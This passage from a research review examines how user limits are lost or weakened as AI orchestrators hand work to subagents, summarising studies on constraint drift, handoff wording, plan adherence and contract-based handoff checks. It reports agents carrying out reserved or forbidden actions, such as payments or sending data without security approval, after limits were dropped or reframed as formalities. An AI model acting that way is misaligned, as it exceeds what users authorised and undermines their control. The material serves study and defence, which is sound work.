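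The supervisors also had to fill in a fixed form for each brief, with a heading for the limits of the user's authorisation. This probably reminded them to pass those limits on. An orchestrator that writes its briefs without a form has no such reminder and might leave out more of the limits.

More than 70% of the lost constraints were lost at the first handoff, even in trees with three handoffs. If every handoff were equally risky, the first would account for only about a third of the losses in those trees. The simple compounding formula therefore overestimates the risk of later handoffs. Cutting a system from three layers to one would still leave the riskiest handoff in place.

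### Careful planners with careless workers

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol reverse the pattern of the other models. At depth 1, its briefs weakened or omitted the user's limit in 63.5% of tasks, but its workers carried out no reserved actions. At depths 2 and 3, workers carried out reserved actions in only 1.5% and 1.0% of tasks. Sol's workers were cautious enough to avoid these actions even when their briefs didn't state the full limit.

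That caution disappeared when Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the top agent and gave all the other roles to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano.

| Models | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol in every role | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Nano in every role | 6.0% | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| Sol at the top, Nano below | 2.7% | 32.0% | 39.5% |

The percentages show how often an agent carried out a reserved action. At depths 2 and 3, the mixed system did far worse than either model by itself. Nano rarely left the limit out of the briefs it wrote, and Sol rarely overstepped the limit when it did the work. The mixed system had neither advantage because Sol wrote the briefs and Nano did the work.

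Cursor's cheapest SQLite runs also paired an expensive planner with cheap workers, and other developers have a financial reason to copy that arrangement. For them, the strongest evidence for a flat system is that going from depth 2 to depth 1 cut violations from 32.0% to 2.7%, while completion fell only from 98.8% to 96.7%. With Sol in every role, the same change would have made almost no difference to safety.

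These results don't isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper trees also had more workers and Xu and colleagues did not give all the trees equal budgets. No published experiment seems to measure constraint retention at several depths while holding compute fixed.

Shen and colleagues found that structure hardly mattered, and their result probably differs because of what the agents could do. In the consultancy, one agent wrote the final document, whereas in the office tasks many agents had tools that could send a payment, and a single careless call was enough to break the limit.

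### Limits that stay in the text but lose their force

An agent can mention a rule in its brief and still tell the next agent that the rule doesn't matter. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift". The constraint may still appear in the first prompt or the final explanation, but it no longer governs the agents' actions.

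*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a constraint can weaken in a single step. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but security hasn't approved it. A reviewing agent notices the missing approval. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The last agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

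In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer correctly identified the obstacle. A model then wrote the handoff in a particular style, and another agent chose an action without seeing the full policy. Any loss after the review therefore came from the handoff.

| Style of handoff | Obstacle weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
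| Shortened, but with the same fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Existing plan placed first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The researchers chose the styles because they might weaken a constraint, and they told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. The percentages therefore don't show how often ordinary orchestrators lose a constraint. The experiment does show that wording matters even when the handoff still contains the information. Handoffs that left the approval for someone else to sort out led to about twice as many forbidden actions as handoffs shortened over several stages, although shortening damaged more of the handoffs.

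The 97.2% figure comes from a condition in which one model wrote all the stages and the final handoff in a single response, so it doesn't show the effect of passing text through a long chain of separate agents. A further comparison of ways to shorten the text changed the number of stages, the wording and the format together, so it can't separate the effect of another handoff from the effect of a worse summary.

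That comparison does show that a test of outcomes can miss a weakened obstacle. Light summarising weakened the obstacle in 25% of runs but caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened it in every run, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of runs.

To confirm that the handoff text caused the forbidden actions, Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 handoffs through two versions of the last agent, then repeated the runs with a full description of the obstacle added. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

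In Sun's experiment, the last agent obeyed a limit that reached it intact, while Qwen and Gemini in the supervisor trees often broke limits that had reached them. The set-ups may explain the difference. Sun's last agent made one choice from a short list and had instructions to stop at an explicit obstacle, whereas the agents in the office tasks had about eleven tools each time and instructions to finish the job. Passing a rule on accurately seems necessary when the next agent depends on the brief, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent with many tools and a job to finish will obey the rule.

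### What one agent loses without a handoff

Avoiding delegation doesn't guarantee that constraints survive, because a single agent can also drift from its instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested agents by having them write a plan and then carry it out step by step. A program checked whether they completed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

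On three benchmarks, covering household tasks, web tasks and software repairs, the agents kept to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth benchmark, also on the web, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. The agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and none with more than ten. For hierarchical plans, which divide a goal into smaller goals, the rate was usually below 25% on the first three benchmarks.

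The researchers then gave hierarchical plans to an orchestrator with workers. Software sent out each part of the plan in turn, which guaranteed the order. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, success on the household tasks was 84%, compared with 48% for the single agent with a plan. Delegation can therefore hold a system to its plan when a program controls the handoffs. However, the agents completed every step of these larger plans in only 30% to 41% of the household tasks.

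Keeping to a plan is different from keeping to a user's limits, because an agent might have a good reason to change the order of its work, and the user may never have seen the plan. The measurements are also rough. When two people checked 100 of the household runs, their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.35), and agreement between the program and the two people was about as low.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) bears more directly on the limits a user sets. It compares how well models follow rules that require actions and rules that prohibit them over a long conversation. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 followed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, while still following the rules that required actions 100% of the time.

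Not every model showed this decline, and its cause is uncertain. The positive rules that lasted required something visible, such as a status line in every answer, so each answer gave the model another example of the rule. A third positive rule left no visible trace, and two other models followed it much less reliably. Visibility may therefore matter as much as whether a rule says "do" or "don't".

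Many of the limits users care about are prohibitions, such as "delete nothing" or "issue no payment before I approve it", which leave no trace when an agent obeys them. In a session with hundreds of turns, a single agent could lose track of such a rule even though it was still in the history. A new subagent with the rule in its brief would avoid this problem at first. Summarising the history may not help the single agent, since even the light summaries in Sun's experiment weakened a quarter of the obstacles.

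This makes the single agent's record in the office tasks less reassuring. It carried out a reserved action in only 0.4% of them, but the tasks required about four steps on average. In a billing migration that runs for days, the same agent would have far more time to lose track of the rule about the EU.

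## Keeping intent without shortening the chain

In Xu and colleagues' office tasks, most of the limits that were lost were dropped at the first handoff, no matter how many handoffs followed. Sun and colleagues eliminated the forbidden actions in their experiment by restoring the full description of the obstacle to the handoff text. Both results suggest that the content of a handoff may matter more than the number of handoffs. If so, developers could keep a deep system and improve what its agents pass to one another.

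### Passing information by reference

An agent can pass on information by copying it, which means writing it out again in the next agent's brief, or by reference, which means pointing the next agent to the stored original. In the billing migration, an orchestrator that copies has to type "keep customer data in the EU" into every brief. If it passes the request by reference instead, it attaches the file or variable that holds the request, and the software delivers the user's exact words however many agents have passed them on.

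Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, describe an agent framework called JAZ that works this way. Its agents act by writing Python code, and everything in an agent's context, including its instructions and the record of its steps, is also a variable in that code. When an agent has filled 70% of its context window, the software prompts it to hand all the remaining work to a new agent. The new agent receives the original instructions and the full history as variables, plus a short progress summary that the old agent writes.

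The researchers tested JAZ on StuLife, a sequence of 1,284 tasks from a simulated university semester. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 need "far recall", or information from more than 50 tasks earlier. The main comparison system ran on the same code and small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and could also start subagents. But its instructions were not available as variables, so each agent had to type them out for its successor. Each agent also had to keep its own record of its steps.

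| System | Far-recall tasks passed | All graded tasks passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent for each task, no memory | 24.8% | 52.5% | $4.40 |
| Instructions copied by hand | 32.0% | 60.0% | $13.10 |
| Letta, an agent with a searchable memory | 61.8% | 70.9% | $42.10 |
| JAZ, passing by reference | 69.9% | 72.6% | $18.30 |

One exam question near the end was about fictional protocols, and the lecture explaining the relevant one had come 497 tasks earlier. JAZ answered it correctly in all three runs. In one of them, it reached the question after 69 successive delegations, and the agent searched the history for the protocols' names, found the lectures and gave the right answer on its next turn. The copying system got the question wrong in all three runs. After dozens of delegations, it had lost both the warning that the protocols were fictional and the instructions for keeping a history,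 and its agent answered from real-world knowledge instead.

So a long chain does not damage text that software passes along unchanged. However, this chain was simpler than ordinary delegation. Each agent handed the whole remaining job to one successor and never had to decide which parts of the request mattered for a subtask, a decision an orchestrator makes in every brief.

The exam question also named the protocols, which gave the agent something to search for. An agent setting up nightly backups may have the user's whole conversation in a variable and still never search it for "EU". JAZ reduces this problem for short texts by displaying variables of up to 50,000 characters in full. The instructions therefore stayed in view, while the agents had to search the much longer history. A developer could likewise show every agent the user's request and store the rest for reference.

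The benefit would probably be smaller in current products. With the invented 3% loss per handoff from the compounding formula, an instruction has about an even chance of surviving 23 handoffs, so it can be lost after dozens of copies even if the chance of losing it each time is fairly low. Claude Code defaults to three layers, so there are far fewer handoffs where an instruction could be lost. Li and colleagues also measured recall, not obedience to limits, and tested only one model on this benchmark.

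JAZ also lets a programmer declare a variable or a spending cap once for every agent in the tree, including subagents of subagents. The paper's examples are tools and budgets, but the same mechanism could deliver the EU rule to every agent without relying on any of them to repeat it.

Other systems also give agents original material. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an orchestrator that assigns mathematical proofs can attach read-only files to a subagent's starting context, such as a list of statements already known to be false. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), after a subagent reports back, the parent agent can reopen the subagent's exact context and let it continue, so the parent doesn't have to rely on the subagent's summary alone.

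### What a brief should contain

When an orchestrator writes its own briefs, general advice may not be enough. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI applications, describes an orchestrator that was instructed to write clear task descriptions and include relevant context. The orchestrator still sometimes failed to tell its coding subagent which data field names the finished program had to use.

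Field names make such losses easy to trace because a name either appears in the brief or doesn't. The benchmark distinguishes cases where the orchestrator never had the name, where it had the name but didn't pass it on, and where the subagent received the name but still made a mistake. Researchers could classify violations of the EU rule the same way, counting only the cases where the orchestrator had the rule but left it out of the brief as losses in the handoff.

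The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief state the exact question, the permitted sources, the permitted tools and actions, the format of the result, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A user's limit such as "create storage only in EU regions" would fit under permitted actions.

In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also want the brief to explain the purpose of the work. Their system has a main agent and one layer of subagents, which can't delegate further. The main agent has to write each brief as if to a new colleague joining the investigation. The brief should explain what to find out and why that matters to the larger question, what the team has established, what remains uncertain, and which leads it has already tried. Subagents given just an instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts the main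 agent had already confirmed, although the researchers don't report how often.

They tested these instructions with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp. The model scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a subagent tool and only a basic description of how to call it, and 57.7% with the full set of instructions. Better briefs may explain part of the last gain, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the other instructions, which encouraged the model to delegate more often and required subagents to cite their sources.

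Lan and colleagues then trained a smaller model on records of successful runs, and its BrowseComp score rose from 43.4% to 68.1%. Before training, the model never started a subagent, even with the full instructions. Training apparently also improved how the model researched on its own. With subagents switched off, the trained model still scored 52.0% on the 200-question sample, compared with 43.5% for the untrained one. The rest of the gain includes the benefit of extra context windows, since the researchers did not match the systems' compute.

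In one published run, the main agent checked its subagents' results against the user's question. The user wanted to identify a motorway from several clues, including that its lead construction consortium had earlier built the first part of a national rail upgrade. Three subagents all proposed the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The main agent compared this answer with the clues and noticed that different consortia had built the motorway and the railway, though they had one company in common. It sent two more subagents to investigate before accepting the answer.

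The published brief for that investigation doesn't fully follow the researchers' own advice. It names the projects and includes precise questions about who led each consortium, but it doesn't quote the clue or explain why the answer matters. The subagent did the job anyway, which raises the question of when a subagent needs to know the wider goal.

### Asking subagents only for facts

In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) deliberately withhold the goal from the subagents. The main agent breaks a question into requests for single facts, and its prompt forbids passing on the original question, even lightly reworded. Each subagent sees only its own request, searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and returns a short answer with evidence. To find out whether two rivers are in the same country, for example, the main agent asks for each river's country and compares the answers itself.

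The researchers tested six models on 3,869 questions. This arrangement raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points over a single agent running on the same model. Part of the gain for the smaller models may come from Qwen3-32B, which wrote the final answer for every team, while the single agents apparently wrote their own. The fairest comparison is probably the one in which Qwen3-32B filled every role, where the gain was 5.5 points. Even there, the researchers did not give the single agent and the team equal token budgets.

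The quality of the main agent mattered more than that of the subagents. When the subagents used the smallest model for their searches, replacing the smallest main agent with the strongest raised the share of exact answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. Giving the subagents the strongest model as well raised it only to 41.8%. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, however, strong subagents helped more than a strong orchestrator. The size of the subtasks may explain the difference, because a subagent that looks up one fact in a fixed collection has few decisions to make.

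A weak main agent can also ask good subagents for the wrong facts. One task was to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The main agent should have asked for his father and then for the father's mother, but it first asked for Hugh's mother. The subagent named her correctly, and the team gave the wrong final answer. The subagent had no way to detect the mistake, though one with the full task might have noticed it.

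None of the versions gave subagents the original question, so the experiment shows that asking subagents only for facts can work well, but not that hiding the goal improves results. Withholding the goal is harmless when the reason for asking doesn't change the subtask's correct answer. For example, Hugh Montgomerie had the same father whether the user was studying family trees or land ownership. The main agent keeps the question and does all the reasoning that depends on it.

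Open-ended work is different because the goal affects what counts as a good result. The main agent could try to settle everything in advance by telling a subagent to "create nightly backups in Frankfurt". This satisfies the EU rule without mentioning it, as long as nothing unexpected happens. But if the Frankfurt region has no capacity, the subagent would need another region. It can try Dublin if it knows why Frankfurt was chosen, but otherwise it might use Virginia.

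Subtask length also helps explain why Lan and colleagues recommend full briefs while Cai and colleagues do well without them. Both teams worked mainly on questions with definite answers, but Lan's subagents in *SearchSwarm* could take 50 turns, while Cai's in *Think Big, Search Small* had at most three. An agent with three turns can't stray far from its task, even if it doesn't know why it is searching.

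### Checking each handoff

A system can also compare each handoff with the user's requirements before the next agent acts. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tests software that does this using a fixed contract, which might list payment limits, approved suppliers or the countries where agents may process data. The check uses no language model, so the same handoff always produces the same verdict. In one simulated insurance case, an agent marked medical data for processing outside the EU, and the software detected the violation when the medical agent passed its work to the fraud agent.

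The study covered 522 trials in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Elina inserted errors into the data and scored the runs with seven fixed checks. The original paper reported gains in all six workflows, but a later audit found that the scoring had rewarded false alarms. The corrected results compare guarded and unguarded runs twice, once leaving out runs that the software stopped without a verified error and once counting those runs as failures.

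| Workflow | Score change, unverified stops left out | Score change, unverified stops counted as failures | Change in model costs, unverified stops left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | +29.1% | −15.9% | −47% |
| Hospital triage | +11.1% | −60.8% | −21% |
| Software development | +0.8% | −23.1% | −1% |
| Process discovery | +7.7% | +7.7% | About 0% |
| Online retail | +10.6% | +8.3% | −17% |
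| Health insurance | +19.1% | −21.1% | −53% |

The first column of results is too favourable as a guide to practice. It excludes 16 of the 25 guarded hospital runs, but a user can't leave out the runs in which a check wrongly stops the work. When Elina read all 94 stops by hand, 35 were false alarms, or about one in every five guarded runs. The formal model's arithmetic of checking left out false alarms, because in that model a check repairs some losses and never interrupts correct work.

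Most of the false alarms came from ordinary software faults. In 22 cases, the software kept a strict setting from earlier trials and then failed to recognise source information that the agents had supplied. In eight more, it treated a valid empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing data. Elina has since fixed these faults, but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs. She works for the company that makes the software, but her correction worsened her own product's results, which makes the revised figures more credible.

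Even a correct stop gives the user only part of what they wanted. A run received full marks if the software stopped it because of a verified error, even though the user received no finished work. The lower costs also came from stopping early, because later agents never ran. Stopping may be the right outcome for a payment that must not go out, but most users would rather have a corrected version of a research report.

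The flat result in software development may also fit the case for passing by reference. Agents in that workflow repeatedly consulted the original specification, and Elina thinks this left less for an outside check to add. However, the software workflow also differed from the others in many ways.

A fixed contract also covers only what someone has written into it. The EU rule is easy to express, but "keep the software reasonably fast" is hard to express. If an agent translates the user's conversation into the contract, a requirement can also disappear in that handoff. The software that checks the contract would then approve later handoffs without checking for the missing requirement.

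### The cost of complete handoffs

Sharing full traces, as Yan recommends, avoids having to choose what to pass on, but it uses up the context space that makes subagents useful. In *SearchSwarm*, the main agent has a context window of 128,000 tokens and each subagent has 64,000, so a history that fills the main agent's window would not fit in a subagent's. When the history does fit, the subagent starts with the clutter that delegation was meant to avoid, which is why Yan's own code reviewer starts with a clean context.

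*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three amounts of context on 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. Subagents received a bare instruction, the main agent's whole context, or the parts of it that the main agent considered relevant. Giving them the selected parts scored highest. The bare instruction left out details from earlier steps, and the whole context often added irrelevant material. But these questions have definite answers, and when a user has set limits, the main agent may judge one of them irrelevant and leave it out.

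Developers could have the software copy the user's messages in full and send them along with a selected history. Suppose a conversation has reached 150,000 tokens, of which the user wrote 2,000. Sending the whole conversation to eight workers takes 1.2 million tokens, and sending only the user's messages takes 16,000. The messages may not make sense alone, because a reply like "yes, the second option" depends on what the agent wrote before it. The agent would still have to supply that context, but it could no longer drop the sentence about the EU.

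Agents can disobey instructions even when the handoff is complete. In Xu and colleagues' deepest trees, Qwen3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro often broke limits that had apparently reached them, so better briefs would have prevented few of those violations. Li and colleagues changed how agents passed on instructions, while Xu and colleagues changed the depth of the tree, so judging which matters more would require an experiment that varies both on the same tasks.

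A developer doesn't need to wait for that experiment before setting limits that software can enforce, such as the regions where an agent's credentials let it create storage.
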